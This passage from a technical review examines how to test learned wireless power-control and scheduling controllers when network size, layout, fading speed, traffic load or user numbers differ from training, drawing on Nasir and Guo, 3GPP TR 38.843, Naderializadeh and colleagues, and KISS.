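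The test also gave fractional programming computing time and channel data that it might not have in practice. On the personal computer that Nasir and Guo used, it took about 15 milliseconds to converge with 19 links and 35 milliseconds with 100. A slot lasts 20 milliseconds, so at 100 links the transmit powers would not be ready in time. Each agent of the learned controller needed less than half a millisecond. Nasir and Guo also call it a generous assumption that every channel gain in the network can be collected with a delay of only one slot. Faster hardware would shorten the computation but would not make the channel gains arrive sooner. A baseline counts as practical only if the test limits it to the data and computing time it would have in the field.

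The strength of a baseline can also change with the test conditions. Nasir and Guo varied the speed of fading (the Doppler frequency) but always trained the unmatched controller at 10 Hz.

| Doppler frequency in the test | Matched | Unmatched | Loss | Fractional programming, delayed data | Unmatched compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Hz | 2.80 | 2.48 | 11.4% | 2.54 | −2.4% |
| 5 Hz | 2.83 | 2.47 | 12.7% | 2.52 | −2.0% |
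| 10 Hz, as in training | 2.78 | 2.50 | 10.1% | 2.44 | +2.5% |
| 15 Hz | 2.85 | 2.45 | 14.0% | 2.47 | −0.8% |
| Random, 2 to 15 Hz | 2.88 | 2.55 | 11.5% | 2.59 | −1.5% |
| No correlation between slots | 2.82 | 2.41 | 14.5% | 2.39 | +0.8% |

The unmatched controller did almost as well at 2 Hz as at 10 Hz, but its 2.5% lead over fractional programming became a 2.4% deficit. Fading at 2 Hz is so slow that the correlation between one slot and the next is 0.98, so fractional programming did nearly as well with delayed channel data (2.54) as with current data (2.55). With uncorrelated fading, the unmatched controller had its largest loss against the matched one but still did slightly better than fractional programming, because the delay hurt that method too.

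A controller can look good because the simple rule it is compared with is weak. When Nasir and Guo put four links in each cell, with four transmitters at the same spot using the same spectrum, full power gave only 0.25 bits/s/Hz per link. The unmatched controller gave 1.06, more than four times as much, although it was 3.6% below fractional programming. Full power is a poor rule here because the four transmitters interfere heavily with one another. Serving the four users in turn would give each about a quarter of the single-link rate of 1.37, or 0.34, without any learning. The simple rule in a test should be one that an engineer would consider using in that network.

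The retrained controller is a reference point rather than an upper limit, because its training may have been too short or too narrow. *Wireless Power Control Based on Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained with distances of 2 to 70 metres between transmitter and receiver, and tested on distances of 1 to 100 metres. It performed about as well as a model trained for the full range, occasionally better, and beat the WMMSE baseline at every density. Without the WMMSE result, similar scores could have meant that both models were poor.

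Demirel and colleagues expect retraining for every site to be impractical. Where it is, the matched controller is useful only for measuring the loss, and the decision to deploy depends on the methods the operator could run instead.

### What each comparison actually changes

The label "unmatched" covers different kinds of change in Nasir and Guo's experiments. The table compares the training and test conditions for each set of sum-rate results.

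| What the tables vary | Unmatched controller's training | What the comparison tests | Loss against the matched controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing of access points, 200 m to 2 km | Same spacing, another layout | A new layout only | About 7–11% |
| Minimum distance of users from their access point | Same minimum, another layout | A new layout only | 10–12% |
| Doppler frequency | 10 Hz | A new layout and, except at 10 Hz, new fading | 10–15% |
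| 50 or 100 links | 19 links | A new layout and a new size | 12.5–13% |
| 2, 4 or a random 1 to 4 links per cell | 1 link per cell | A new layout and more links per cell | 14–15% |
| The same link numbers in a street canyon | 1 link per cell, channel model not stated | A new layout, more links per cell and possibly a new channel | 12–16% |

In the spacing tests, both controllers had trained at the spacing they were tested on, with access points 200 metres apart in one test and 2 kilometres apart in the other. The results therefore do not show whether a controller trained at one spacing would work at another.

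A new layout alone caused a loss of 6.9% with access points 200 metres apart, and 12.4% with access points a kilometre apart and no user within 200 metres of one. The matched controller trained on the same positions and shadowing used in the test, so it could adapt to that one layout. The 12.5% loss at 100 links is barely greater than the loss a new layout can cause at an unchanged size, so it is weak evidence that the larger size did any additional harm. The losses of 14% to 15% with several links per cell are stronger evidence of an effect beyond the new layout.

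The street-canyon tests used a different channel model, for small urban cells with antennas 10 metres above the ground. Nasir and Guo state that the unmatched controller trained with a single link per cell, but not on which channel. If it trained on the original channel, these tests changed the channel as well as the number of links. If it trained on the street-canyon channel, they changed only the number of links and the layout. A street-canyon test with one link per cell could have separated the two effects, but the published tables don't include one.

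The unmatched controller was 0.6% to 3.4% ahead of fractional programming in the street canyon and 0.6% to 3.6% behind it on the original channel. The ranking changed because delayed data reduced fractional programming's rate more in the street canyon, by up to 16% compared with at most 10% on the original channel. The unmatched controller's loss against the matched controller was similar on both channels, so its lead does not mean that it handled the street canyon better.

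To separate the effect of a change in spacing from that of a new layout, a tester needs one more controller in each test. Suppose the test layout has access points a kilometre apart. One controller trains on that layout, a second on a different layout with the same spacing, and a third on layouts with access points 200 metres apart. The difference between the first two controllers' scores is the loss due to a new layout, and any further loss by the third is due to the new spacing. The same design works for a change in traffic, density or channel.

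### Fairness and other measures

In a separate set of experiments, Nasir and Guo trained controllers for proportional fairness and reported the sum of the natural logarithms of all users' average rates. A difference between two such sums is hard to read directly, but it converts into a typical percentage loss per link. If D is the difference and n the number of links, then

typical loss per link = 1 − exp(−D/n)

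With access points a kilometre apart, the matched controller scored 21.25 and the unmatched one 18.45. The difference of 2.80 is 0.147 per link, which corresponds to a 13.7% loss in the geometric mean of the 19 link rates. Dividing 2.80 by 21.25 would not give a meaningful percentage, because the result would depend on the unit used for the rates.

| Distance between access points | Sum-rate loss | Typical loss per link under fairness | Unmatched compared with fractional programming, under fairness |
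|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 6.9% | 7.6% | −2.4% |
| 600 m | 9.8% | 7.2% | +5.2% |
| 800 m | 11.1% | 9.1% | +5.7% |
| 1 km | 10.1% | 13.7% | +1.4% |
| 2 km | 10.3% | 17.7% | +0.7% |

The last column again uses channel data one slot old. In tests at the one-kilometre spacing, moving the users farther from their access points gave losses between 7.9% and 12.1%. At the widest spacing, the loss under fairness is much larger than the sum-rate loss, although only the layout changed in both cases. The unmatched controller still raised the typical rate 5.7-fold compared with full power at a spacing of one kilometre.

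The conversion does not show how the loss is distributed. A difference of 2.80 could mean that all 19 links lose 13.7% each, or that one link loses 94% and the other 18 lose nothing. In the second case, a caller on that link could lose service. A test for infrastructure therefore needs to report each user's rate, or at least the 5th-percentile rate, alongside the fairness score.

Measuring only throughput can also miss a loss of reliability. *LOLLA* (2026) tested controllers for link adaptation, which choose how much data to put into each transmission. The controllers were trained on a channel without a direct path between transmitter and receiver, and one of the tests used a channel with such a path. The LOLLA controller, which learns a correction to the standard rule, delivered 15% more data than the rule did, but 27% of its data blocks arrived with errors. Another controller, which chose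 the transmission rate directly, delivered 23% less data than the rule and had errors in 52.7% of its blocks. On throughput alone, LOLLA would have counted as a success, but its error rate may be unacceptable for a voice call, where there is little time to resend data.

### Differences that may be chance

Many margins in these comparisons are only a few per cent, and Nasir and Guo's tables give averages without a measure of spread. Their full-power results give a rough idea of it. If every access point always transmits at full power, a link's long-run average rate depends on the layout and the range of fading, but not on how fast the fading changes. Yet the full-power average was 1.21 at 5 Hz, 1.37 at 10 Hz and 1.57 with uncorrelated fading. Most of that variation must come from the random layouts.

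Comparing the controller's scores at different Doppler frequencies is therefore risky. Comparing two methods at the same frequency is safer, because both ran on the same layouts, but a difference of 0.8% between averages of ten or so simulations may still be chance. The fairness and sum-rate results are not directly comparable either. A fairness score of 21.25 over 19 links corresponds to a geometric mean of 3.06 bits/s/Hz, which is higher than the 2.78 average that the matched controller reached when it maximised the sum-rate. This would hardly be possible if both results used the same layouts and units.

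Training adds another source of variation, because two runs of the same procedure can produce controllers of different quality. In their single-cell experiments, Iradukunda and colleagues trained a deep Q-network ten times and compared it with a Q-learning controller that kept its estimates in a table. The variance in throughput between training runs was 584 times as large for the deep Q-network as for the tabular controller, or about 24 times as large in standard deviation. A single good run would therefore have been poor evidence for the method. An operator who has chosen one frozen controller should test that exact controller, since the average quality of other training runs does not protect users from a bad one.

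A better analysis is to subtract the baseline's score from the controller's on each test layout and examine the distribution of the differences. The subtraction removes the variation that comes from some layouts being harder for every method. The distribution shows whether a 2.5% average lead consists of small gains on nearly every layout, or of large gains on some and serious losses on others.

### 3GPP's generalisation cases

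Mobile-network standards use a similar distinction between matched and unmatched training. 3GPP, which develops these standards, has examined machine learning in the 5G radio interface (NR) in technical report TR 38.843, *Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) for NR air interface*. The report has been under formal change control since December 2023. A November 2023 draft, 3GPP's *R2 input to TR 38.843*, defines the following cases, where A and B are different scenarios or configurations.

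| Case | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| 1: same scenario | A | A |
| 2: different scenario | A | B |
| 3: mixed training | A and B, possibly with others | One of the scenarios in the mixture |

3GPP measures the loss by comparing the result for Case 2 or 3 with that of a model trained only on the test scenario (Case 1). This is again a retrained comparator, but a looser one than Nasir and Guo's matched controller, which trained on the test layout itself. Case 1 only requires data from the same scenario, so both controllers in their spacing tests would qualify, and the 7% to 11% difference between them would not count as a generalisation loss.

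In Case 3, the training mixture includes the test scenario, so the case shows whether one model can handle several known scenarios. A good result would not establish that the model can handle a scenario left out of the mixture.

3GPP's results for predicting a radio channel differ widely between cases. Companies trained models at one user speed, tested them at another, and measured how closely the predicted channel resembled the true one. In tests at 30 km/h, two companies found that training at a different speed reduced this score by 2% to 4.6%, while nine found reductions between 5% and 72%. When training included mixed speeds, 11 companies found losses generally below 4.5% across all the test speeds, but six companies still found larger losses at some speeds, up to 44%.

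The choice of baseline also mattered when 3GPP evaluated learned channel prediction for users downloading files. Eight companies found that it gave higher throughput than using the latest measurement, and one found that it gave lower throughput. Against a conventional predictor, such as a Kalman filter, which uses the channel's past behaviour to predict how it will change, three companies found a gain and three a loss. Part of the apparent benefit of machine learning therefore came from predicting the channel at all, which a conventional method can also do.

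Two companies that simulate the same scenario may still produce different tests. 3GPP's *Proposed update for TR 38.843 with RAN4 part* (2025) reports an exercise in which a device compresses a channel measurement and the network reconstructs it. The companies generated their data from the same written assumptions, but reconstruction accuracy varied by as much as 30% to 50% depending on whose data they used for training and testing. When they trained and tested on a common dataset, combined from five companies' data, their results agreed to within about 2%. A Case 1 result is therefore hard to reproduce unless the tester publishes the data or the simulator along with the scenario's parameters.

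### Whether the cases apply to schedulers

3GPP limited TR 38.843 to channel feedback, beam management (selecting the direction of a narrow radio beam) and positioning, and did not evaluate controllers that set access-point power or schedulers. The study describes these functions as a way to develop a framework for "these and other use cases", so a tester can reasonably apply its test cases to a scheduler. The numerical results do not apply to a scheduler, because an error in predicting a channel has a different effect from a wrong decision to transmit.

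Other 3GPP work comes closer but does not fill the gap. 3GPP describes a separate study as covering energy saving, load balancing between cells and the handover of moving users. 3GPP's *Moderator summary on AI/ML for 6GR* (2025) lists power control for device transmissions and scheduling for "token traffic" among the proposed uses of machine learning in 6G. These were proposals for study, not agreed test requirements. Samsung also proposed that 6G studies adopt the 5G method of evaluating generalisation.

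In March 2026, 3GPP divided the 6G work on machine learning among its groups. According to Ofinno's *The 7 GHz Bandwidth Deal* (2026), a briefing by a company that follows the standards, the category "AI-based radio resource management" covers matters such as how often a device takes measurements and how to reduce the interruptions they cause, although its name could suggest schedulers.

The proposed 2025 update contains some rules for device tests that would also suit a scheduler. 3GPP uses existing non-learned performance as the baseline where there is one, and warns against tests that a device can pass while performing poorly in the field. The tester keeps the device's configuration fixed and varies the environment between tests, for example the user speed, the carrier frequency or the mix of indoor and outdoor users. For a scheduler, this would mean fixing the neural network's weights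 and the scaling of its inputs. A device passes if it reaches a minimum performance in the specified scenarios and does not become significantly worse in others. The update does not define the minimum or "significantly", so anyone who borrows the procedure has to set both thresholds before the test.

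## Testing with different numbers of users and access points

Nasir and Guo moved one controller from 19 links to 100. The loss in such a test depends on the two sizes and on the direction of the move. A cross-test grid covers many pairs of sizes in both directions. The tester chooses several configurations, such as 4, 6, 8 and 10 access points, trains one controller on each, and runs every controller on all of them. Each row holds one controller's scores, and each column holds the scores on one test configuration.

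Let R(i, j) be the score on configuration j of a controller trained on configuration i. The share lost in the move is

loss = 1 − R(i, j) / R(j, j)

Both scores come from the same column, and therefore the same test networks, so the loss does not include the difficulty of configuration j. Training is the most demanding part of a grid. Four configurations with five training runs each produce 20 controllers, and testing each controller on all four configurations takes 80 tests.

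### The reference case from 2020

Naderializadeh and colleagues built two cross-test grids, both for networks in a square 500 metres wide. In one grid, every network has 4 access points, and the number of users varies from 16 to 40. In the other, every network has 40 users, and the number of access points varies from 4 to 10.

They trained two types of controller. One is a version of the deep Q-network (DQN) that uses a second neural network to reduce overestimates of future reward. The other is an advantage actor-critic (A2C), which gives each action a probability and raises it when the action turns out better than expected. For each type and configuration, they trained five controllers from different random seeds, each for 2,000 episodes of 2,000 slots. Every episode had a new random layout, and the final test used another 1,000 random layouts.

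Nasir and Guo's matched controller was trained on the test layouts, but none of these controllers were, so a loss caused only by a new layout is not counted as a loss due to network size.

When training and test configurations matched, both types of controller beat taking turns on sum-rate and 5th-percentile rate. With 4 access points, they also had a considerably higher 5th-percentile rate than full reuse, and the DQN equalled or beat ITLinQ, which needs central control. With 40 users, both types fell behind ITLinQ on the 5th-percentile rate as the number of access points grew, even though they had trained with the same number as in the test. So if a controller trained on a smaller network falls behind ITLinQ on a larger one, the change in size is not necessarily the cause.

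In the grid with varying user numbers, all the controllers still performed well on both sum-rate and 5th-percentile rate. Which type of controller did better depended on the training network. Among controllers trained on 16 users, A2C did much better than the DQN as users were added, especially on sum-rate. Among those trained on 40, the DQN tended to do better, especially on the 5th-percentile rate. These differences partly reflect each type's strengths in matched tests, where A2C had the higher sum-rate and the DQN served the weakest users better.

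In the grid with varying numbers of access points, most controllers again kept their gains. The exception was the DQN trained with 4 access points, whose 5th-percentile rate fell as the number of access points rose. A test that measured only the sum-rate could have missed this drop. Naderializadeh and colleagues published these results only as curves.

The same group had earlier reported that a DQN transferred well in nearly the same situation. In *When Multiple Agents Learn to Schedule*, Naderializadeh, Sydir and colleagues trained a DQN on 4 access points and ran it on up to 10. Its performance stayed close to that of an exhaustive search, which tries every combination of active and silent access points in each slot. But each access point had a single user, so the controller only had to decide whether to transmit. Each agent also received data about the three strongest interferers and the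 three links it interfered with most, whereas the later design used the three nearest access points. Training lasted 100,000 episodes instead of 2,000, although the episodes were shorter. Any of these differences could explain why one DQN transferred well and the other did not.

### Separating size from density

Increasing the number of access points from 4 to 10 in the same square changes several things at once. The density rises from 16 to 40 access points per square kilometre, so users are closer to their own access point and to the interfering ones. With the number of users fixed at 40, the average per access point falls from 10 to 4. Each agent's list holds only three neighbours, so it leaves out six of the nine.

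Having fewer users per access point does not by itself explain the DQN's failure. Both grids include the DQN trained with 4 access points and 40 users, and its performance held up when the users were reduced to 16, which also leaves 4 per access point.

The same comparison makes it unlikely that padding is the only cause. If each user were equally likely to belong to any access point, only about 0.1% of access points in the training network would have fewer than three users and so need padding. The share would be about a fifth both with 4 access points and 16 users and with 10 access points and 40 users, yet the DQN had trouble only in the network with 10 access points. The other possible causes are the number of interferers, how close they are and the missing information about them, but the published grids cannot separate their effects.

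Two more test networks would help. The table compares them with the published test networks, for a controller trained on a network with 4 access points and 40 users.

| Test network | Side of square | Access points | Users | Access points per km² | Users per access point | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published: fewer users | 500 m | 4 | 16 | 16 | 4 | Users per access point |
| Published: more access points | 500 m | 10 | 40 | 40 | 4 | Size, density and users per access point |
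| Additional: wider | 790 m | 10 | 100 | 16 | 10 | Size |
| Additional: denser | 316 m | 4 | 40 | 40 | 10 | Density |

Losses in the wider and denser networks would suggest that size and density, respectively, are the cause. The wider network also has a smaller share of its access points near the edge, where interference comes from fewer directions. Comparing the controller with one trained on the wider network would show how much of a lower score is due to this difference.

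*Power Allocation for Delay Optimization in Device-to-Device Networks* (2025) tests a controller with more links than it was trained on, at both constant and rising density. The controller combines reinforcement learning with a graph neural network and sets the power of direct links between devices. It was trained on 6 links in a 500-metre square. The first test adds links and enlarges the square to keep the density at 24 links per square kilometre, and the average delay stayed stable as the network grew. The second adds links within the original square, which increased the delay, though it remained below that of the non-learned methods. This suggests that the controller handled larger networks better than denser ones, although interference would also have raised the delay of a controller retrained for the higher density.

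The average delay covers only delivered packets, so if a link in a dense network stops transmitting, the packets still in its queue are not counted. In the study's six-link test, WMMSE left 834 packets waiting after 300 slots and the learned controller left 142. Tests with different network sizes should report this backlog for every link, along with the delay. WMMSE is also a weak baseline for delay, because it maximises the sum-rate and takes no account of queues.

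Even at constant density, some of this controller's inputs depend on network size. It divides each link's backlog by a network-wide total (the square root of the sum of squared backlogs). If all links have equal queues, the resulting input is 0.41 with 6 links and 0.20 with 24. The stable delay suggests that the controller tolerated this shift, but a tester should check for such network-wide totals before assuming that each agent's inputs stay the same in a wider network.

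### Small to large and large to small

Naderializadeh and colleagues found that controllers trained with more agents generally still did well in sparser networks, while those trained with few agents might not scale up. This may be because some access points in a randomly placed network of 10 have few close neighbours, as they would in a sparse network, whereas an agent in a network of 4 access points never has more than three interferers.

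The amount of training data may also affect the results. All controllers trained for the same number of episodes, but 10 agents produce 2.5 times as many experiences per slot as 4 agents. Training the 4-agent controller for 2.5 times as many episodes would show whether it needed more varied data or only more data.

In tests where networks grew at roughly constant density, Garcia Camargo and colleagues found that graph networks trained on larger graphs did better when scaled up further but slightly worse on networks of 500 nodes. An operator with many small sites should therefore also test a controller trained on a large network on smaller ones.

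### What the averages leave out

Naderializadeh and colleagues plotted the mean and standard deviation of the five training runs when the training and test networks matched. In the cross-test grids, they plotted only the means to keep the figures readable. The published grid therefore does not show whether all five controllers declined for the DQN that failed, or only one or two.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Scheduling for Wi-Fi Multi-Access Point Coordination* (2025) plots results in a more informative way. Its training curves track the 99th-percentile delay of the worst-served device in each episode, and give both the mean and the full range over ten training runs. This shows bad runs and badly served devices that an average could hide. The same plot would work for every cell of a cross-test grid.

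The 5th-percentile rate can also fail to show that some users receive almost nothing. A test with 1,000 layouts of 40 users each has 40,000 users. If the percentile covers all of them together, 2,000 users lie below it, and their rates could drop to zero without changing it. In a single layout with 16 users, 5% is less than one user. A test report should therefore state whether the percentile covers all layouts together or each one separately, and give the number of users who received almost nothing.

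Naderializadeh and colleagues tested the current version of each controller on 50 validation layouts after every ten episodes, and at the end they kept the version with the highest score. The score was the mean rate per user plus three times the 5th-percentile rate. They chose the 50 layouts so that, under both full reuse and turn-taking, the average and 5th-percentile rates were within 5% of those for 1,000 random layouts.

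This procedure makes a small validation set representative for two simple rules, but not necessarily for a learned controller. If 1% of layouts cause a serious failure, a random set of 50 has a 60% chance of containing none of them. The validation layouts also had the same numbers of access points and users as the training layouts, so the procedure selected the version that did best on the training configuration. Another version from the same run might have transferred better. The 1,000 test layouts were random, so the selection does not make the test easier. But the grids only show how one selected version from each run transfers, with its input scaling recalculated for each deployment.

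### Size claims from 2025 and 2026

Some recent studies compare a controller transferred to a different network size with one retrained for that size. *MANET-GNN* (2026) does this for power allocation in ad hoc networks, where devices relay data for one another. It tested two controllers, one trained on 10 devices and the other on 30, on 200 new networks of 30 devices. The transferred controller remained effective, but the retrained one did better.

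However, the two controllers also differed in depth. The one trained on 10 devices collected information from up to three relay steps away, and the other from up to five. In a separate experiment with all controllers trained on 30 devices, increasing the depth improved performance at first. Some of the difference between the two controllers may therefore come from depth rather than the size of the training networks. Adding a controller with a depth of three steps, trained on 30 devices, to the same comparison would separate the two effects.

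Network size can also mean the number of radio channels. *Graph Neural Networks for Resource Allocation in Interference-limited Multi-Channel Wireless Networks* reports that a controller trained on 2 channels kept 98% of the design's best sum-rate when tested on up to 10 channels. This figure, like the paper's figure for more links, covers only the sum-rate.

In other studies, "scalability" means only that the training method works for networks of several sizes. *Cells on Autopilot* (2026) describes a controller that adjusts the settings by which phones choose a cell. To demonstrate scalability, the researchers retrained it on an area with 3.2 times as many cells, where it outperformed the conventional rule. They had to change the training procedure because the reward stayed near zero with the original training settings. The result is useful to someone who plans to retrain for every area,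 but it doesn't show how the original controller would perform in a new area without retraining.

Oh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Model-Aided Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Random Access Network Optimization*, likewise report results for several numbers of devices. They describe the network at each moment with two numbers per device and one for the channel, or 9 numbers for 4 devices and 17 for 8. The controller's input is a history of these states and past actions, and they adjust the history's length to the number of devices to keep the input size roughly stable. They train new controllers for each number of devices. A plot of such results can look like a size-transfer test, but it contains only the diagonal of the grid, where each controller is tested with the number of devices it was trained on. A reader can tell the two apart by checking whether the same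 trained weights produced all the points on a curve.

### Schedulers with a varying number of users

In a working cell, users arrive and leave while the scheduler runs. *DRL-Based Scheduling With Support to Time-Varying Number of Active Users* (Nascimento, Lins and Klautau, 2023) presents a scheduler for up to five users: a drone, a car and pedestrians. The neural network always has five outputs. The program replaces the outputs of absent users with large negative numbers before selecting a user, so the probability of choosing an absent one is practically zero. This technique, called invalid-action masking, keeps the controller from wasting slots on absent users.

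They compared a scheduler whose inputs give every user a fixed position with one whose inputs move the active users' data to the top of the list. The scheduler with fixed positions earned more reward in every test episode and lost fewer packets, while the one with sorted inputs earned no more reward than serving the users in turn. Fixed positions let the controller learn, for example, that one input always belongs to the drone, which has the most traffic. That knowledge could mislead the controller if another kind of user took the drone's place.

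The test used episodes that were not used in training, but never more than five users. It shows that the scheduler can handle a changing number of users within the trained range. The scheduler would need another output to serve a sixth user. The test compared the scheduler with only two non-learned methods, serving users in turn and choosing them at random, so it does not show whether the scheduler beats proportional fairness.

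*Flexible Reinforcement Learning Scheduler for 5G Networks* (Paz-Pérez, Tato and colleagues) removes the upper limit on the number of users by processing them in small groups. The neural network receives the data of W users at a time, together with the minimum, average and maximum of each measurement over all users. With seven active users and W = 2, it runs on four groups. The program then combines the outputs into shares of the spectrum.

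With four users, up to three of them active at once, proportional fairness delivered an average of 8.69 Mbit/s with a delay of 13.4 milliseconds, and the learned scheduler with W = 1 delivered 10.0 Mbit/s with a delay of 7.64 milliseconds. With 11 users, up to seven of them active, the schedulers' averages differed little, but the learned scheduler's maximum delay stayed near 30 milliseconds, while proportional fairness peaked at about 50. The simulations lasted two seconds, and each user started and stopped at fixed times.

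Paz-Pérez and colleagues do not report testing a scheduler trained on one scenario in the other. The neural network would not need to change for such a test, but its inputs include the total number of users, which is always 4 in the smaller scenario. Training there cannot teach the controller how to respond to a total of 11, so its performance in the larger scenario is hard to predict. Training on several totals, or removing that input, would be worth trying before such a test.

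Je-Gal and Lee (2026), in *Factorized Scheduling Principle*, did move a scheduler between numbers of users. They learned a formula that gives each user a priority score from that user's own measurements:

score = sum of one curve per measurement + sum of one surface per pair of measurements

The scheduler tends to serve the user with the highest score. Like the proportional-fairness ratio, the scoring formula works for any number of users because adding a user does not change the others' scores. For the same reason, the scheduler cannot change its priorities when the cell becomes crowded.

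They trained the formula once, on 10 users, and tested it on 5 to 20. They did the same with the Whittle index, a classical priority rule. They trained the other methods separately for each number of users, because those methods had a fixed number of inputs. Every test except the one in the first column also changed the distribution of the users' measurements. The table gives the average reward (higher is better).

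| Method | 10 users, as in training | 5 users | 10 users | 15 users | 20 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned formula, trained on 10 users | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.103 | −0.285 | −0.781 |
| Whittle index, estimated on 10 users | 0.114 | 0.096 | 0.115 | −0.337 | −0.888 |
| Neural additive model, trained for each number | 0.129 | 0.131 | 0.109 | −0.251 | −0.752 |
| PPO, trained for each number | 0.107 | 0.129 | 0.104 | −0.372 | −0.971 |
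| DQN, trained for each number | 0.112 | −0.073 | −1.313 | −1.965 | −2.609 |

The formula's reward falls steeply between 10 and 20 users. The rewards of methods trained on 20 users also fall steeply, so most of the drop comes from the harder task. At 20 users, the formula scores close to the neural additive model, which adds up separate contributions from each measurement, and higher than PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method. At 5 users, it scores lower than both. Percentage losses would be meaningless because rewards can be negative.

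Keeping the number of users constant does not necessarily keep the test conditions constant. With 10 users in both training and test, the DQN's reward dropped from 0.112 to −1.313 when only the users' measurements changed, while PPO's barely changed. The retrained methods are also not a fully matched comparison, because they were trained with the same number of users as in the test but on different populations. The formula's lead over PPO at 20 users may therefore mean that the formula copes better with a new population, rather than that it lost no performance when moved from 10 users to 20.

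### Controllers that keep learning

All the controllers above stop learning before the test. *KISS* (Wojnar, Rusek and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that start untrained and learn while the network runs. The task is random access, in which stations share one channel without a scheduler. In each time slot, every station decides whether to transmit. If exactly one does, its packet arrives, and if several do, all their packets are lost.

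The best behaviour depends directly on the number of stations. If each of N stations transmits with probability p, the share of slots with a successful transmission is

throughput = N p (1 − p)^(N − 1)

Throughput is highest at p = 1/N, where it approaches 1/e, or about 0.37, in large networks. Five stations with p = 1/5 achieve 0.41. If their number rises to 20 with the same p, throughput drops to 0.06, whereas the best p would give 0.38. Stations with p = 1/20 achieve 0.20 when only five remain, about half of what is possible. A fixed rule designed for few stations thus loses much more when the number grows than one designed for many loses when it shrinks, because collisions waste more slots than transmitting too rarely does.

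In KISS, every station has its own neural network, whose input is limited to what the station observed in the last ten slots and does not include the number of other stations. A station earns a reward for a successful transmission and a penalty for a collision or for waiting too long with data to send. Wojnar and colleagues tested networks of up to 40 stations, with five random seeds and 95% confidence intervals. When all stations always had data to send, throughput stayed at about 0.4, and the stations' transmission probability closely followed 1/N, where N is the number of stations.

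KISS's throughput also stayed at about 0.4 as stations joined or left, apart from slight, temporary drops after each change. A learning method with a fixed cycle of ten slots worked perfectly with 10 stations, but with 15 its throughput was only 0.6 and it shared the channel unfairly. This throughput is still higher than KISS's, but someone has to match the cycle length to the network.

Wojnar and colleagues measured fairness with Jain's index, which is 1 when all stations have the same number of successful transmissions. When they removed the penalty for waiting, throughput rose to about 0.85 with 35 stations, but the index fell below 0.1 because a few stations took over the channel. The index detects this kind of takeover well but is much less sensitive to a single excluded station. If 39 of 40 stations have equal shares and one has nothing, the index is still 0.975. A size test should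 therefore also report the lowest individual throughput.

They present KISS as a tool for studying access strategies, not as a protocol ready for use. In the simulator, every station can hear every other, signals do not weaken with distance, and only collisions cause errors. The results therefore provide little evidence about interference between access points, but the experiment shows why online learning requires a different test.

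A tester can run a frozen controller on thousands of separate layouts, in any order, and then install the same weights. When a controller learns online, its weights depend on everything that has happened since the start, so the test has to cover the learning procedure. Each deployment is in effect a new training run, so one long simulation is only a single sample. The tester needs many such simulations, with stations joining and leaving in different orders.

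Time also enters the result. If each change reduces throughput by a share d for r slots, and changes occur every T slots, the average loss is

average loss = d × r / T

provided that the network recovers before the next change. Suppose a change halves throughput for 2,000 slots. If changes are 100,000 slots apart, the average loss is 1%, but if they are 5,000 slots apart, it is 20%. A report should give the depth and duration of the drops separately, because users notice an interruption even when the long-run average is high.

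The test should also run long enough to add stations both early and after the learning rate has reached its minimum. In KISS, the learning rate falls to a hundredth of its initial value over 60,000 training steps, or 12,000 slots at five steps per slot, and random exploration declines towards zero. Stations that have run for a long time may therefore adapt more slowly than they did at first. A new station that starts with the published settings initially chooses at random between transmitting and listening. It would transmit in about half of all slots and spoil about half of the other stations' transmissions until it had learned to transmit less often.

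A frozen controller with a record of recent collisions could adapt to a change without learning, by transmitting less often whenever collisions increase. To measure what online learning contributes, a tester can copy the stations' weights just before a change, freeze one copy, let the other continue to learn, and run both through the same arrivals and departures. If the frozen copy does equally well, the operator can use a frozen controller, which is easier to test in advance.

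## Testing with different traffic loads and channel conditions

In a full-buffer test, every user always has data waiting, so the result is a data rate. In a working network, data arrive at their own pace, and the access point keeps a queue of unsent data for each user. After each slot,

queue length = max(0, previous queue length + arrivals − data served)

A queue is stable if its length stays within bounds. If data arrives faster on average than it is sent, the queue is unstable, and its length and the delay keep growing for as long as the load lasts. A full-buffer test can show that a controller delivers a lower data rate, but not whether that rate can keep up with demand.

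### How a small loss leads to unlimited delay

Suppose a matched controller can serve a user at 100 packets per second and an unmatched one at 95. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and random service times, the average delay is 1/(service rate − arrival rate).

| Arrivals per second | Delay with 100 served per second | Delay with 95 served per second |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 ms | 22 ms |
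| 90 | 100 ms | 200 ms |
| 97 | 333 ms | Grows without limit |

A full-buffer test would show a 5% loss, whatever the load. At 97 arrivals per second, the unmatched controller's queue grows by two packets every second. After five seconds, the queue has grown by only ten packets, adding about a tenth of a second of delay, so a short test could miss the problem. After an hour, 7,200 packets are waiting, and a new one waits 76 seconds.

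With full buffers, a controller also cannot make the mistake of serving an empty queue. *Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces* (2023) describes a server that chooses between two queues and becomes unstable if it too often serves an empty one while the other has data. The neglected queue then grows to lengths that never occurred in training. Wigmore, Shrader and Modiano (2024), in *Intervention-Assisted Policy Gradient Methods for Online Stochastic Queuing Network Optimization*, also warn that neural networks extrapolate poorly to such states, and they combine the network with a classical policy that guarantees stability.

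In the benchmark *QGym* (2024), the reinforcement-learning method PPO failed to stabilise the queues in every setting until the researchers restructured its policy to enforce work conservation, which keeps a server from standing idle while work is waiting. Those tests used general queueing networks. The same change does not carry over directly to radio, because an access point sometimes has to stay silent to let its neighbour transmit.

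Suppose that in the border layout with two access points, each user needs 2 bits/s/Hz on average and each access point transmits whenever it has data. When only one access point has data, its user receives 6.66 bits/s/Hz and the queue empties quickly. When both have data, each user receives only 1.57, so both queues grow and the interference continues. Taking turns would give each user 3.33 and keep both queues stable. At a demand of 0.5, the queues stay stable even if each access point transmits whenever it has data, so training only at that load does little to teach a controller to wait.

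### Training at one load and testing at another

Zhang and Guo (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Cell Spectrum and Power Allocation*, tested this kind of mismatch. They simulated cellular networks with 19 access points and 57 devices, arranged either in a regular grid with three devices per access point or in a random layout with two to five. In every 20-millisecond slot, each access point either selects a device and a power level or stays silent on each of three 20 MHz sub-bands. Packets of 0.5 megabits arrive at random. A sub-band operating at 1.25 bits/s/Hz carries one packet per slot.

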